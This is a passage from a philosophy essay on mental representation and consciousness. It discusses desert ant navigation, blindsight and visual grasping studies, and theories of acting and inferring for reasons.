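With 25 ants in each group, the control ants searched around 10.20 m from the release point. Those on stilts searched around 15.30 m, and those with the shortest legs around 5.75 m. The researchers then returned the ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. This time the ants on stilts searched around 10.55 m and those with the shortest legs around 10.25 m, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

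The control ants were in much the same position as the imaginary one. Experimenters had moved them away from the route home, and they ran almost exactly the distance that would otherwise have taken them to the nest. The ants on stilts made an additional error. After one had run 10 m towards home, its running total had probably fallen by only about two thirds of that, so it kept going. On Shea's account, this error began in the state that registers distance covered, which then made the total wrong. When an experimenter just carries an ant, the total can be wrong about the nest without any mistake about the distance walked.

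The results bear on what the home vector represents. The table compares four candidates in three situations.

| Possible content | Ant carried 2 m east | Stilts for the return only | Stilts for both journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many strides the ant has taken away from the nest | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| How far the ant has walked from the nest | Correct | Incorrect during the run | Incorrect |
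| How far away the nest is, as a fixed distance | Incorrect | Incorrect during the run | Incorrect |
| How far away the nest is, in the ant's own strides | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| *Does the ant reach the right place?* | *No* | *No* | *Yes* |

Only the last candidate is correct when the ant succeeds and incorrect when it fails. This counts in its favour on Millikan's and Shea's accounts, because those accounts use correct representation to explain success. There is also some reason to think that selection favoured strides over fixed distances as the content, even though an ant's strides corresponded to fixed distances before anyone glued bristles to ants. Workers of this species differ in size, and larger ones take longer strides, so a single inherited rule suits them all if it works in each ant's own strides.

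### Thermostats and bacteria

If a useful correlation were enough for content, far too many things would have it. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms, and the makers use it to switch off the heating because it bends in this way. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this directs them downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that harms them. On Millikan's account, the pull of the magnet represents the direction of safer water, but many philosophers think a theory must be wrong if it implies that bacteria have representations.

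Dretske could answer that the thermostat's function comes from its makers, and that the bacteria don't learn, so no content explains what they do. Burge would say that neither has perceptual constancies. Shea excludes the bacteria because their responses depend on a single cue at the surface of the organism. He also excludes a plant that closes its flowers in the evening only because the temperature drops. But if the plant also responds to fading light, he thinks its internal states may well represent the time of day.

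Shea has a good reason for thinking that a second sensor makes this much difference, odd as that seems. The reason resembles Wright's point that content has no place in an explanation that is complete without it. We can explain everything the first plant does by saying that cold closes its flowers. The second plant responds in the same way to cold and to fading light, which are physically quite different. Unless we mention that both are signs of evening, it looks like a coincidence that they have the same effect.

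The cat that turns towards a rustle passes this test too. A sound on the left reaches the left ear sooner and is louder there. If both differences make the cat turn its head the same way, we can explain why by saying that its auditory state represents a sound on the left.

A thermostat with one sensor for sunlight and another for heat also passes, and Shea accepts that such a device has states with content. He adds that describing it this way explains little more than describing its wiring would. Attributing content to a thermostat is less of a problem than it sounds, because something can have content without having experiences or reasons. People may resist the idea mainly because they assume that a thermostat with contentful states would also have a mind.

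### A fly or a small dark thing

When a small dark object moves across a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's eye respond and its tongue shoots out. The cells also respond if an experimenter throws a pellet. Their state is then incorrect if it represents a fly, but correct if it represents a small dark moving thing, in which case the frog was just unlucky. Natural selection does not seem to settle which of these the state represents, because the small dark moving things in the frog's usual surroundings were mostly flies, so frogs that caught such things also caught flies.

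The objection is serious because the candidate theories differ on whether there was an error. Millikan can say that frogs survived because they swallowed food, not because they swallowed something dark, so the state represents food. Karen Neander instead holds that a state's content is determined by the function of the component that produces it. In the comparable system in toads, that function is to respond to small dark moving objects. According to Shea, the correlation with small dark things explains the frogs' success only if we add that such things were usually nutritious, whereas the correlation with flies explains it directly.

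Shea concedes that his account leaves some indeterminacy. It does not settle whether the frog's state represents a fly or a flying nutritious object, and he doubts that such a simple system makes that distinction. The choice among the remaining candidates does not affect the pellet case, however, and is mainly about which English words best describe the frog's state. Leaving that state less definite than a belief is not a flaw in a theory, because the state has only one use. Further uses would narrow down its content, as with the rat and the poisoned food.

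A different problem arises when an animal responds to one thing but benefits because of another. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus that like the red colour of the setting sun. The colour draws them uphill at dusk, away from predators called snorfs, which hunt only in the valleys. On theories like Millikan's, a kimu's state represents that there are no snorfs in a certain direction, even if no living kimu has ever come across one. Pietroski thought it obvious that kimus represent only redness. Shea replies that we probably imagine them consciously seeing red, and that if they are as simple as the systems he discusses, they do represent which direction is free of snorfs.

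This reply has a drawback. If a kimu climbs the hill on an evening when snorfs happen to be hunting there, Shea's account implies that the kimu's state was wrong about snorfs, while Pietroski would say only that the kimu was unlucky. The intuition that the kimu saw the red light correctly is hard to dismiss, even if we try to ignore conscious experience. The home vector is an easier case, because the ant started at the nest and its state depends on how it has moved since then.

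### Representation or relay

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that many of the states scientists call representations are only links in a causal chain. He compared them to the firing pin of a gun, which moves and sets off the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger. The pin's movement reliably depends on the trigger, and designers include the pin for this reason, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey thought Dretske's indicators are no different. Learning may recruit a state to cause a movement because that state occurs when there is a peanut, but afterwards the state only passes on an effect.

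The example shows that reliable dependence plus a useful effect is not enough for representation. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, says that cognitive scientists posit representations to explain how a system performs a task, and that these representations stand for other things, often outside the system. To answer Ramsey's objection, we need to say what an internal state does that makes it reasonable to describe it as standing for something.

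The home vector plausibly meets this demand. The ant builds it up from many separate movements, retains it while picking up food, and then uses it to return to a nest it can't currently detect. Ramsey's own view leaves room for such states, since he accepts that a map or model inside a system can be a genuine representation if the system uses it in place of the thing it models. Someone could describe the ant's every stride and neural signal without mentioning the nest, but that description would not explain why ants that have taken very different routes all run towards the same hole in the ground.

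Dretske's peanut state does less. If it occurs only in response to one kind of light and causes only one kind of reach, it is quite similar to a firing pin. A defender can point out that the animal's successes changed the link between the state and the movement, whereas the results of firing a gun don't change its firing pin. That difference is real, but it concerns how the link arose and does not show that the state now does more than pass on an effect.

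Shea requires more, since a state must be involved in robust behaviour and combine different cues, which rules out many relays. His requirement also gives an explanatory reason for treating some internal states differently from others, which bears on McDowell's view that content inside a mechanism is only "as if". A defender of McDowell could accept that the explanations are useful and still insist that the ant, not its path integrator, represents the nest. This distinction makes little difference for the home vector, because it explains the behaviour of the whole ant.

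### Why learning matters

Dretske singled out learning because he wanted content to explain why an individual animal behaves as it does. Natural selection explains why there are many ants that run home along their home vectors. He thought it does not explain why *this* ant does so, since its genes would have given it the same connections whatever its own states had indicated. When an animal learns to reach for a peanut, by contrast, its own states and rewards change its connections.

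Shea considers this a mistake. If home vectors had never corresponded to the positions of nests, ants would not have inherited the habit of following them, so the correspondence helps explain each ant's run. Dretske is right that the connection with the individual is closer when a habit is learned. An animal can lose a learned habit once the rewards stop, but an ant may be unable to lose an inherited one. This difference affects how content explains behaviour, not whether a state has content, and Dretske himself accepted that inherited states can have it.

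Shea thinks learning is important mainly because it can give new states specific contents. Evolution can do this to some extent. If human infants have inherited a mechanism for learning faces, and one of them uses it to learn his father's face, the new state has the function of tracking his father. But much learning is more general. Someone who hears a loon may learn the pattern of its song, and the general function of picking up useful patterns does not settle whether the resulting state represents loons, one particular loon or just a pattern of sound. Feedback can settle such questions once the state guides behaviour. In one of Shea's examples, a person in an experiment learns to press a different key for each of two pictures because correct choices earn points. Evolution could not have given these states such specific functions.

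Feedback can also work against survival. A rat may learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its own brain, although this does it no good. Shea accepts that the rat has acquired a new task function, so states that help it press the lever can have content. It would be hard to explain what these states represent with a theory that used only the interests of genes.

Accounts based on either kind of history face an objection about exact duplicates. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of a real ant. The copy would run just as a real ant does, but it would have no evolutionary past and would never have learned anything, so on these accounts its states would at first have no content. Shea gives little weight to intuitions about such cases. He relies on the past because what a state has achieved can explain why an animal behaves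 as it does now, whereas what it might achieve in future cannot. In his view, the duplicate's states could acquire content once its behaviour had helped to keep it alive.

Like animals, artificial neural networks can learn by feedback. Shea notes that useful correlations can develop inside a network as training adjusts it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses such networks to test ideas about representation, because researchers can observe and alter a network's internal states far more freely than a brain's.

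## What do blindsight and related cases show?

Unlike ants, people can say what they are aware of, so studies of patients can compare what an internal state does with what the person reports experiencing. Evans's own human example was blindsight.

### Guesses and obstacles

Blindsight can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, a region at the back of the brain that receives most of the signals from the eyes. Each side serves the opposite half of the visual field, so a patient with damage on the right may report seeing nothing to her left. Researchers used forced-choice tests, borrowed from work on animals, to discover that some of these patients still take in visual information. For example, the experimenter shows a horizontal or vertical line in the blind area, and the patient has to say which it was, even if she thinks nothing was there. If she had no information about the line, she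 would be right about half the time.

Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues published a classic study, *Visual Capacity in the Hemianopic Field Following a Restricted Occipital Ablation*, in 1974. Their patient, D.B., had lost part of his right visual cortex in an operation and said he saw nothing in the affected part of his left visual field. They asked him to reach towards targets there, and to guess whether a line was horizontal or vertical and whether a figure was an X or an O. He reached with considerable accuracy and guessed well above chance, as long as the figures were large enough. He was surprised by his results and insisted he had only been guessing.

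However, Phillips notes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that D.B. sometimes had a "feeling" that the figure was smooth or jagged. Later tests also suggested that he could not detect shapes. He could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he had probably distinguished the X from the O by the orientation of their lines.

The behaviour of T.N., a patient who had lost the use of his visual cortex on both sides after two strokes, looks less like guessing. He used a cane in daily life, but a film by Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues shows him walking down a long corridor and skilfully avoiding the barriers they had placed there. In *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), they concluded that other visual pathways can support such skills without awareness. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*,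 a later study, adds that some tissue in the damaged region had survived, but that T.N. could not report any of the small circles researchers showed him at 64 positions on a screen.

*Unconscious knowledge* points out that nobody made T.N. choose between answers, so his behaviour seems more independent than D.B.'s. But the film of T.N.'s walk is less informative in other ways, because it does not show which features of the barriers he was responding to.

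### Which explains which?

In both patients, visual information affects behaviour but seems neither to be experienced nor to enter freely into reasoning. Evans would say that it is not experienced because it does not reach reasoning. Bermúdez and Macpherson object that the explanation may run the other way, and that the information does not reach reasoning because it is not experienced. They distinguish three claims:

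1. Some perceptual information is not experienced, and this is why it does not feed into reasoning.
2. In a subject who can reason, no perceptual state is an experience unless it can feed into reasoning.
3. In any creature at all, no perceptual state is an experience unless it feeds into a system that applies concepts and reasons.

Evans needs the last claim because he applies his requirement to animals. Bermúdez and Macpherson think blindsight supports only the first claim, and that the other two do not follow from it.

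They also think that blindsight is an odd model for animals. Researchers have produced blindsight in monkeys by removing visual cortex, which makes sense only if a monkey with blindsight differs from an ordinary one. Nicholas Humphrey describes the best-known of these monkeys, Helen, in *Phenomenal consciousness*. She seemed completely blind after the operation, but within hours of Humphrey starting to play with her, she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. This behaviour does not show whether she experienced anything.

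Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig's *Blindsight in monkeys* (1995) reports tests on monkeys with brain damage on one side. The monkeys could locate lights in the affected half of the visual field very well, but when they had a separate response for "no light", they used it for those same lights. So ordinary monkeys' responses to light differ from blindsight in some way that affects the monkeys' own choices. Evans could accept this and say that an ordinary monkey simply has more uses for what it sees, but he would still need to argue that none of those extra uses amounts to experience unless the monkey has concepts.

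Evans has a better answer about D.B. He could use blindsight only to show that a link between input and useful behaviour is not enough for experience, and base the reasoning requirement on his claim about what a subject is. He could also say that being available to reasoning is part of what makes information a conscious experience. In that case, the lack of experience cannot be a separate event that stops the information from reaching reasoning. Bermúdez and Macpherson assume that it can be, and the behaviour of blindsight patients is the same on either view.

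A third possibility is that damage to the visual cortex causes both failures. The surviving signals may be too weak, or in the wrong form, to produce an experience or to influence reasoning. If so, neither failure explains the other. To choose between the explanations, we would need cases in which either experience or access to reasoning occurs without the other.

One experiment suggests that information people do not experience can influence their thought. In *Blindsight and shape perception*, Anthony Marcel describes showing two patients ambiguous words, such as "bank", in their intact field while they heard the same words spoken. Just before each one, another word, such as "money" or "river", appeared briefly in the blind field. The word in the blind field strongly biased which meaning the patients gave. If the result is sound, the patients' thoughts depended systematically on information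 they did not experience, though Evans took such dependence to be enough for experience. The result is surprising given how poorly D.B. saw shapes, and it comes from only two patients.

Evans could reply that the patient cannot base a judgement on the hidden word. She thinks of a river bank, but she cannot judge that the word "river" appeared. This reply uses his account of how perceivers base judgements on informational states, and it makes his condition stricter than requiring only that thoughts depend on input.

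Block's imaginary case of "super-blindsight" is harder to answer in this way. A patient learns to prompt himself to guess, until the thought that there is an X in his blind field simply comes to him and he trusts it. He can reason from this thought like any other, yet he has no visual experience of the X. Evans could insist that the man learns about the X only by noticing what he is inclined to think, much as someone might infer the direction of a sound from the turning of her own head, but Block's description includes no such inference. If the case is possible, availability to reasoning is not enough for experience, although it could still be necessary. Block did not claim that any actual patient was like this.

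### Is blindsight unconscious?

So far, I have accepted patients' reports that they see nothing. Phillips argues that they do see consciously, but very poorly and abnormally, and are reluctant to call it seeing.

His argument uses signal detection theory, which treats the signal from a stimulus as varying from one occasion to the next. Even with no stimulus, there is some signal. A person's sensitivity, *d*′, is the difference between the average signal with the stimulus and the average without it, measured in standard deviations. When someone has to say whether there was a stimulus, she needs a criterion, a level that the signal must exceed before she says yes. If she has to say which of two intervals contained the stimulus, she can just pick the one with the stronger signal.

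Suppose that *d*′ is 1.5 and that a patient's criterion is two standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages. On the theory's standard assumptions, she will say yes on only about 11% of trials with a stimulus. But with the same sensitivity, she will choose correctly about 86% of the time in the two-interval test. She would seem to have blindsight, although a single signal produces all her answers.

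The numbers are plausible. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, tested a patient, G.Y., who had lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex in an accident at the age of eight. His criterion was close to two in yes-or-no tests but close to zero in forced-choice tests. This difference was enough to explain the gap between his performance in the two kinds of test when the targets were moving, but not when they were stationary, because he then also seemed less sensitive in the yes-or-no tests. Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that his criterion might be unstable for stationary targets, which would make his sensitivity look lower than it was.

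If Phillips is right, patients should report more awareness when their criterion is less strict. Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked G.Y. to press a button when he saw something in his blind field, and he hardly ever pressed it. When they asked him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same stimuli across large parts of that field. Another patient, S.L., first classified each trial as "seen" or "guessed", and later rated her experience on a four-level scale. Some of the trials she had called guesses turned out to include weak experiences, and when she reported no experience, she performed at chance. In *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998), Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche likewise found that G.Y.'s ability to discriminate stimuli correlated with his awareness of them.

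In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli but deny that this awareness explains what the patients can do. The patient S.L. performed at chance in four of the five tasks, yet reported awareness on more than half the trials. She might have been aware that something had appeared without being aware of the features she had to identify. A patient who is aware only that there is a line cannot use that awareness to tell whether it is horizontal.

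They also appeal to an experiment on G.Y. in which researchers weakened the stimuli in his good field until he could discriminate them only as well as those in his blind field. He then reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field but on only 3% in the blind one. He was equally willing to bet on his answers in both fields, so he was not generally more cautious about the blind one. But his bets in the blind field were less closely related to whether his answers were right.

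Phillips answers that two people can do equally well at a task without seeing the same thing. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of a traffic light that it means stop, while someone who cannot see shapes can tell from its colour. If G.Y.'s two fields give him different experiences, he may have different standards for reporting them. Michel and Lau reply that reported awareness also varies within the blind field when contrast or speed changes, and that performance does not change to the same degree. Assuming a hidden experience in each of these cases would be ad hoc.

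Some unspecific experiences could still help a patient guess. G.Y. said that red stimuli gave him a stronger feeling than green ones. In one experiment he told red from blue correctly 92% of the time, but only 48% of the time if he kept his eyes closed until after the colours had appeared. He may therefore have relied on how strongly each colour's sudden appearance struck him, without seeing either colour. If so, Phillips's view of some discriminations is easier to defend than Michel and Lau suggest. But such feelings do not explain why G.Y. reported awareness so much less often in one field than in the other when he performed equally well in both.

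Michel and Lau also distinguish a person's criterion for saying yes from a *perceptual* criterion, the level a sensory signal must reach to produce any experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people do not constantly have faint experiences of elephants. If damage leaves the signal below the perceptual criterion, a patient who says "no" correctly reports that she sees nothing. Phillips prefers his own account because it needs only one criterion, but simplicity counts for less if there is independent evidence for both. Michel and Lau cite perceptual illusions that shift the criterion without changing sensitivity.

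I do not think either side has won. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* plausibly attributes the dispute to disagreement about how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness, which more precise measurements alone cannot settle. New cases have not resolved the matter either. *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis*, from 2024, describes J.K., a former athlete who experienced himself as blind after a car accident but could still hit a baseball or catch a Frisbee. Brain scans found no damage to his visual cortex, so he is a less clear case than G.Y.

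A more recent dispute bears on the objection about the direction of explanation. Michel's *Consciousness Doesn't Do That* (2026) challenges the evidence that particular mental functions require consciousness. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with much of the paper but criticises its treatment of signal strength. The worry behind his title is that stimuli people consciously perceive may also produce stronger signals in the brain. What people can do only with those stimuli may then depend on signal strength and not on consciousness, which again raises the possibility of a common cause. If this applies to blindsight, Bermúdez and Macpherson cannot assume that a lack of experience keeps the information out of reasoning.

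If Phillips is right, Evans can't use blindsight as an example of perceptual information without experience, but the reasoning requirement could still be true. D.B. would have had a faint experience and used it to choose an answer, which is some evidence that it was available to his thinking.

### Posting a card

Evidence about the control of movement does not depend on whether patients see anything at all. In 1988, carbon monoxide poisoning left a woman known as D.F. with severe difficulty in seeing shapes, although she could still see colours and textures. *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (1991) reports how Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues tested her with a slot set at different angles. When they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, without reaching for it, she did badly. When they asked her to post the card through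 the slot, she did almost as well as people without brain damage, and she began turning the card towards the right angle before her hand reached the slot.

D.F. showed the same pattern with blocks. She could not use her finger and thumb to indicate how wide a block was, but when she picked blocks up, she opened her hand wider for wider ones. Goodale and Milner explained this with a theory of two visual pathways. One runs towards the lower side of the brain and enables people to recognise things; D.F.'s poisoning had badly damaged it. The other runs towards the top of the brain and guides movements as they happen.

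The information that guided D.F.'s hand was available only briefly. In a 1994 study, Goodale and colleagues showed her an object, removed it, and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up. Her grip no longer matched the object's width. So the information behind her skill can be used in far fewer inferences than the information ordinary sight provides. Someone with ordinary sight who sees the angle of a slot can remember it, describe it or cut a matching hole in a box.

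In 2012, Thomas Schenk questioned whether vision alone was responsible for D.F.'s ability to match her grip to an object's width. He found that her grip stopped matching the width when she saw the object in a mirror and her hand closed on nothing. Robert Whitwell and colleagues replied in 2014 with an experiment in which she saw objects of different widths but always touched one of the same width. Her grip still varied with the width of the object she saw. She may need to touch something for her normal grasping system to work, but she could not have learned the widths by touch in that experiment.

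Her case is a problem for Bermúdez and Macpherson, who tie experience to the control of action and not to reasoning. Information about the slot's angle guides how D.F. turns her hand, yet she does not seem to experience that angle. They could apply the condition they added for sleepwalkers and say that this information is not integrated with the rest of her mental life. But the obvious sign of this is that she cannot use the information to judge, remember or plan, and relying on that sign brings their account closer to the one they rejected.

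Another possibility is that D.F. experiences the slot's angle but cannot bring it under a concept. She would then be a counterexample to Evans, because she can reason but her experience of the angle would never reach her reasoning. Her failure to match the angle counts against this, since matching does not require her to name it. That failure is not decisive, because matching and naming may depend on the same damaged pathway. Any test of what she experiences has to rely on a response she chooses to make, so it also tests what she can use in choosing a response.

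### Does an illusion fool the hand?

If two pathways work separately in healthy people, an illusion might affect what they see but not how they reach. Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Melvyn Goodale tested this in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand* (1995). A disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. The researchers used thin solid discs instead of drawn ones, and asked people to pick up one disc if the two looked the same size and the other if they looked different. The illusion affected which disc people chose. But the widest opening between finger and thumb, measured before the hand touched the disc, depended mostly on the disc's true size.

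This would be a case of one person having two conflicting contents at once. Her experience would represent the disc incorrectly as larger than its neighbour, while the state controlling her hand would represent its size correctly. However, the two tasks were not quite comparable, because a person judging which disc looks larger compares two discs, each with its own misleading surroundings, but picks up only one. The judgement may therefore be affected by both illusions and the grasp by only one.

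Karl Kopiske and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* (2016), with 144 people in four laboratories. They found that the illusion affected grasping about as much as it affected performance on several perceptual tasks. They also tested the suggestion that the illusion only seems to affect grasping because the fingers avoid the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles, and concluded that this could not explain the effect.

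I would trust this study over the earlier one because it is larger and its tasks are better matched. It removes the best-known evidence that healthy people can see an object as one size while grasping it as if it were another. The two pathways could still do different jobs while sharing a size estimate that the illusion has already distorted. D.F.'s results are also unaffected, although they come from a damaged brain that may have adapted.

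### Choosing a target and controlling a hand

In *Visual Experience and Motor Action* (2001), Andy Clark used the work on D.F. and on illusions to argue against what he called the assumption of experience-based control. Many philosophers had assumed that experience is so detailed because people use the detail to control their movements. Clark proposed experience-based *selection* instead. On his view, conscious vision presents the world in a form that suits reasoning and memory, so that a person can decide what to act on and what kind of action to perform. Other states, which the person need not experience, determine the details of the movement.

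Suppose a woman sees a mug and a glass on a table and decides to pick up the mug by its handle. Her experience lets her identify the mug, remember that it is hers and choose to grip it rather than push it away. It need not specify how far apart to hold her fingers at each moment. Clark compared her to someone who directs a distant robot by pointing out an object on a screen and leaves the robot to work out how to reach it.

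The illusion studies no longer give this proposal much support, but there is other evidence for it. In 1986, Goodale and colleagues asked people to point at a light and moved it slightly while their eyes were jumping towards it. The participants did not notice the move and could not say which way the light had gone, yet they adjusted their reach to its new position. In 2000, Laure Pisella and colleagues found that people sometimes redirected a fast movement towards a target that had shifted, even when they had been told to stop if it moved. People in both studies seem to have made the correction without deciding to.

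These results fit Clark's view that some control of movement does not depend on experience, but they do not show that experience never controls movement. Someone threading a needle watches the gap between the thread and the needle's eye, and seems to adjust her fingers because of what she sees. Clark could say that her experience only selects a series of small targets, but if each slight adjustment counts as selecting a new target, it is hard to tell selection from control.

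Clark's view gives Evans some support. If experience serves to present things for choices that draw on reasoning and memory, we have reason to expect experience and access to reasoning to occur together. Evans's appeal to intuition did not provide such a reason. But a cat also selects a target when it pounces on one of two mice, and it may remember which hole the mouse came from. Clark's proposal does not require the cat to have concepts unless selecting and remembering always require them.

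### Which of the four questions does this evidence answer?

These experiments provide little evidence about whether an action-guiding state has content at all. Researchers describe the state that turns D.F.'s card as registering the slot's angle, but a philosopher who thinks the state merely passes on an effect, without representing anything, can accept every measurement. A theory such as Shea's gives a reason to attribute content to the state, because its correlation with the slot's angle explains why she succeeds with slots at many angles. Given such a theory, the experiments help to establish *what* the state represents.

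These cases bear most directly on whether states that guide action are experiences. D.F.'s posting and people's unnoticed corrections are good evidence that visual states can guide complex actions without the person experiencing what those states register. Blindsight may be further evidence, if Phillips is wrong. None of this shows that a state must be available to reasoning to be experienced, because availability and experience are usually both missing in these cases, and we cannot tell whether one depends on the other.

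The evidence is less conclusive about whose information it is. T.N. himself walks round the barriers and D.F. herself posts the card, so the information would be theirs if guiding the whole person's behaviour were enough. Evans requires that they be able to think with it, and measuring how well they walk or post could not show that this requirement is wrong.

Whether the patients act for reasons depends on which part of the action we mean. D.B. had a reason to say something, since the experimenter had asked him to, but by his own account he had no reason to say "X" rather than "O". Phillips thinks the visual information probably was a reason for him, because it informed a voluntary choice rather than simply causing an involuntary movement. D.B. would not have given it as his reason, but his surprise at his results shows only what he knew about his choice and doesn't settle what the choice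 was based on.

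## Can an agent act for a reason it cannot state?

Whether visual information was D.B.'s reason for saying "X", or merely caused him to say it, depends on what acting for a reason involves. Some philosophers think that an agent must recognise a reason as a reason to act for it. Others think that even a rat can act for reasons of its own.

### Reasons and mere causes

Suppose a man crosses the street to buy bread because he believes the bakery opposite is open. It is Sunday and the bakery is shut, but he has slept badly and forgotten what day it is. He also hasn't noticed a loose roof tile that is about to fall where he was walking. The tile is a normative reason for him to cross, since it counts in favour of crossing even though he doesn't know about it. His motivating reason, the one he acts on, is that the bakery is open, although this is false. His bad night is merely an explanatory reason,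 since it helps explain why he crosses but he doesn't see it as counting in favour of crossing.

Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a motivating reason must also be a cause. Suppose the man also wants some exercise and knows that crossing will give him a little. He then has two reasons to cross, but he may be crossing only for the bread. Davidson thought the best explanation of the difference is that the man's wish for bread caused him to cross and his wish for exercise did not.

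Ten years later, in *Freedom to Act*, Davidson showed that a desire and a belief can cause behaviour without being the agent's reason for it. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand goes slack and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the movement, which got him what he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally or for a reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

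Unlike an ordinary action, the nervous climber's movement would have been the same even if it had been useless to him. If the rope ran through a clamp that opened only when squeezed, a climber who meant to drop his companion would squeeze it. The nervous climber's hand would still go slack, and his companion would be safe.

This explains Davidson's case but does not solve the general problem. In 1979 Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to stimulate whichever muscles will carry them out. The movements suit the man's ends, yet it is doubtful that he is acting. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, notes that philosophers disagree about how to define the right kind of causation, and even about whether anyone can. He also cites John Turri's example of a belief with a deviant cause. Because of a neural malfunction, a man's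 belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, but it is not his reason for believing this.

### Taking something to be a reason

One could argue that the lettuce is not the man's reason because he does not regard it as one. John McDowell holds that rational agents respond to reasons *as* reasons. An animal that runs from danger responds to something that is a reason to run, but it cannot step back and ask, as a person can, whether the danger is a good enough reason. McDowell thinks this ability matters even when a person runs without stopping to think. He therefore counts neither a knee-jerk reflex nor an animal's flight as a response to a reason as such.

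Paul Boghossian makes a similar demand on inference. In *What is inference?* (2012, in print 2014), he describes someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Boghossian asks what makes this an inference, since one thought can also cause another by mere association. He contrasts this person with a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but it is not his reason for the second.

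Boghossian's answer is the taking condition, which Smithies quotes: inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion because of that. Boghossian set practical reasoning aside, so the condition does not directly apply to action. The corresponding condition for action would be that an agent must take a consideration to support what she does, and do it because of that.

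Even this condition would not require her to put her reason into words. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) says that in quick, effortless inferences people only tacitly take their premises to support their conclusions. He compares this with using an iPhone. People first learn explicit rules for unlocking it and later unlock it while thinking about something else, but they try to recall the rules if the phone does not respond.

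The condition excludes many animals. A piping plover feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines what it sees with stored information. Boghossian replies that the depressive's thoughts also interact because of their contents. He is interested in inferences that establish a thinker's reasons and for which we can hold the thinker responsible. He thinks such inferences require a kind of control that animals do not seem to have, and he also excludes the visual system and computers.

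The best-known objection is that the condition leads to a regress, a problem that goes back to Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. There are two ways it can arise:

1. To infer that the streets are wet, the thinker must take it that the rain supports this conclusion. If he reached that view by inference, he must first have taken something else to support *it*, and so on without end.
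2. Suppose he already takes the rain to support the conclusion. He still has to get from "it rained" and "that it rained supports the conclusion that the streets are wet" to "the streets are wet". That step looks like another inference, which would need another taking state.

Boghossian answers the first problem by saying that in basic cases people have a vivid intellectual impression that their premises support a conclusion, rather than inferring that they do. To answer the second, he describes a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention guides his strokes without his having to infer anything from it.

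Smithies disagrees about the tennis player. The man plays a backhand because he intends to if the ball comes to his left and believes that it is coming there. Combining the two is an inference, though he has no time to make it consciously. Smithies also finds a conflict between Boghossian's answers. An intellectual impression is supposed to be able to justify an inference without needing support itself because it is a conscious experience. But the taking states in quick inferences are tacit, so they are not conscious impressions. Boghossian might say that a tacit state is what remains of an earlier impression, as with the rules for the phone. That could be true of an adult who once thought about whether rain makes streets wet, but it is much less plausible for a toddler.

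In Smithies's example, a toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know that her father is home, and it is hard to see how she could know this without inferring it from the sound. Yet she presumably lacks the concept of one thing supporting another, which Boghossian thinks children may acquire at three or four. We may not hold her responsible for the inference, but Smithies points out that we do not hold toddlers responsible for their actions either, although they act for good and bad reasons. He suggests that responsibility requires the ability to reflect on one's reasons, not just to have them.

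The taking condition also does not rule out deviant causes. Suppose the climber takes the weight on the rope to be a reason for letting go, and this thought makes his hand go slack. Taking the weight to be a reason caused the movement, but he still has not let go for that reason. Smithies makes the same point about belief with a man who takes his own fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and who comes by association to believe that he is the King of Spain.

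Wright (2012) concludes that we should drop the condition. He treats inference much like rational action, so that a thinker infers a conclusion when her reason for accepting it is that she accepts the premises. This account relies on the notion of acting for a reason without explaining it. A less drastic response is to keep the condition but require less for a thinker to count as taking her premises to support her conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue in *Inferential Transitions* that she does so implicitly if rules built into her cognitive system guide the transition between them. But the condition then no longer requires her to recognise anything as a reason, and that requirement was what attracted those who share McDowell's view.

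### Levers, numerals and context-bound reasons

Susan Hurley's *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) rejects the demand for recognition altogether. Hurley argues that animals can act for reasons without full conceptual abilities, which she defines as abilities to recombine parts of thoughts freely and use them in any context. In *Making sense of animals*, she gives two conditions for a reason to be the agent's own. The first is holism, which means that what the agent does depends jointly on what it perceives and what it is trying to achieve. The same perception can then lead to different actions, and the agent can try different means to the same end. The second is that the agent can make mistakes, so that using the wrong means to one end differs from using the right means to another.

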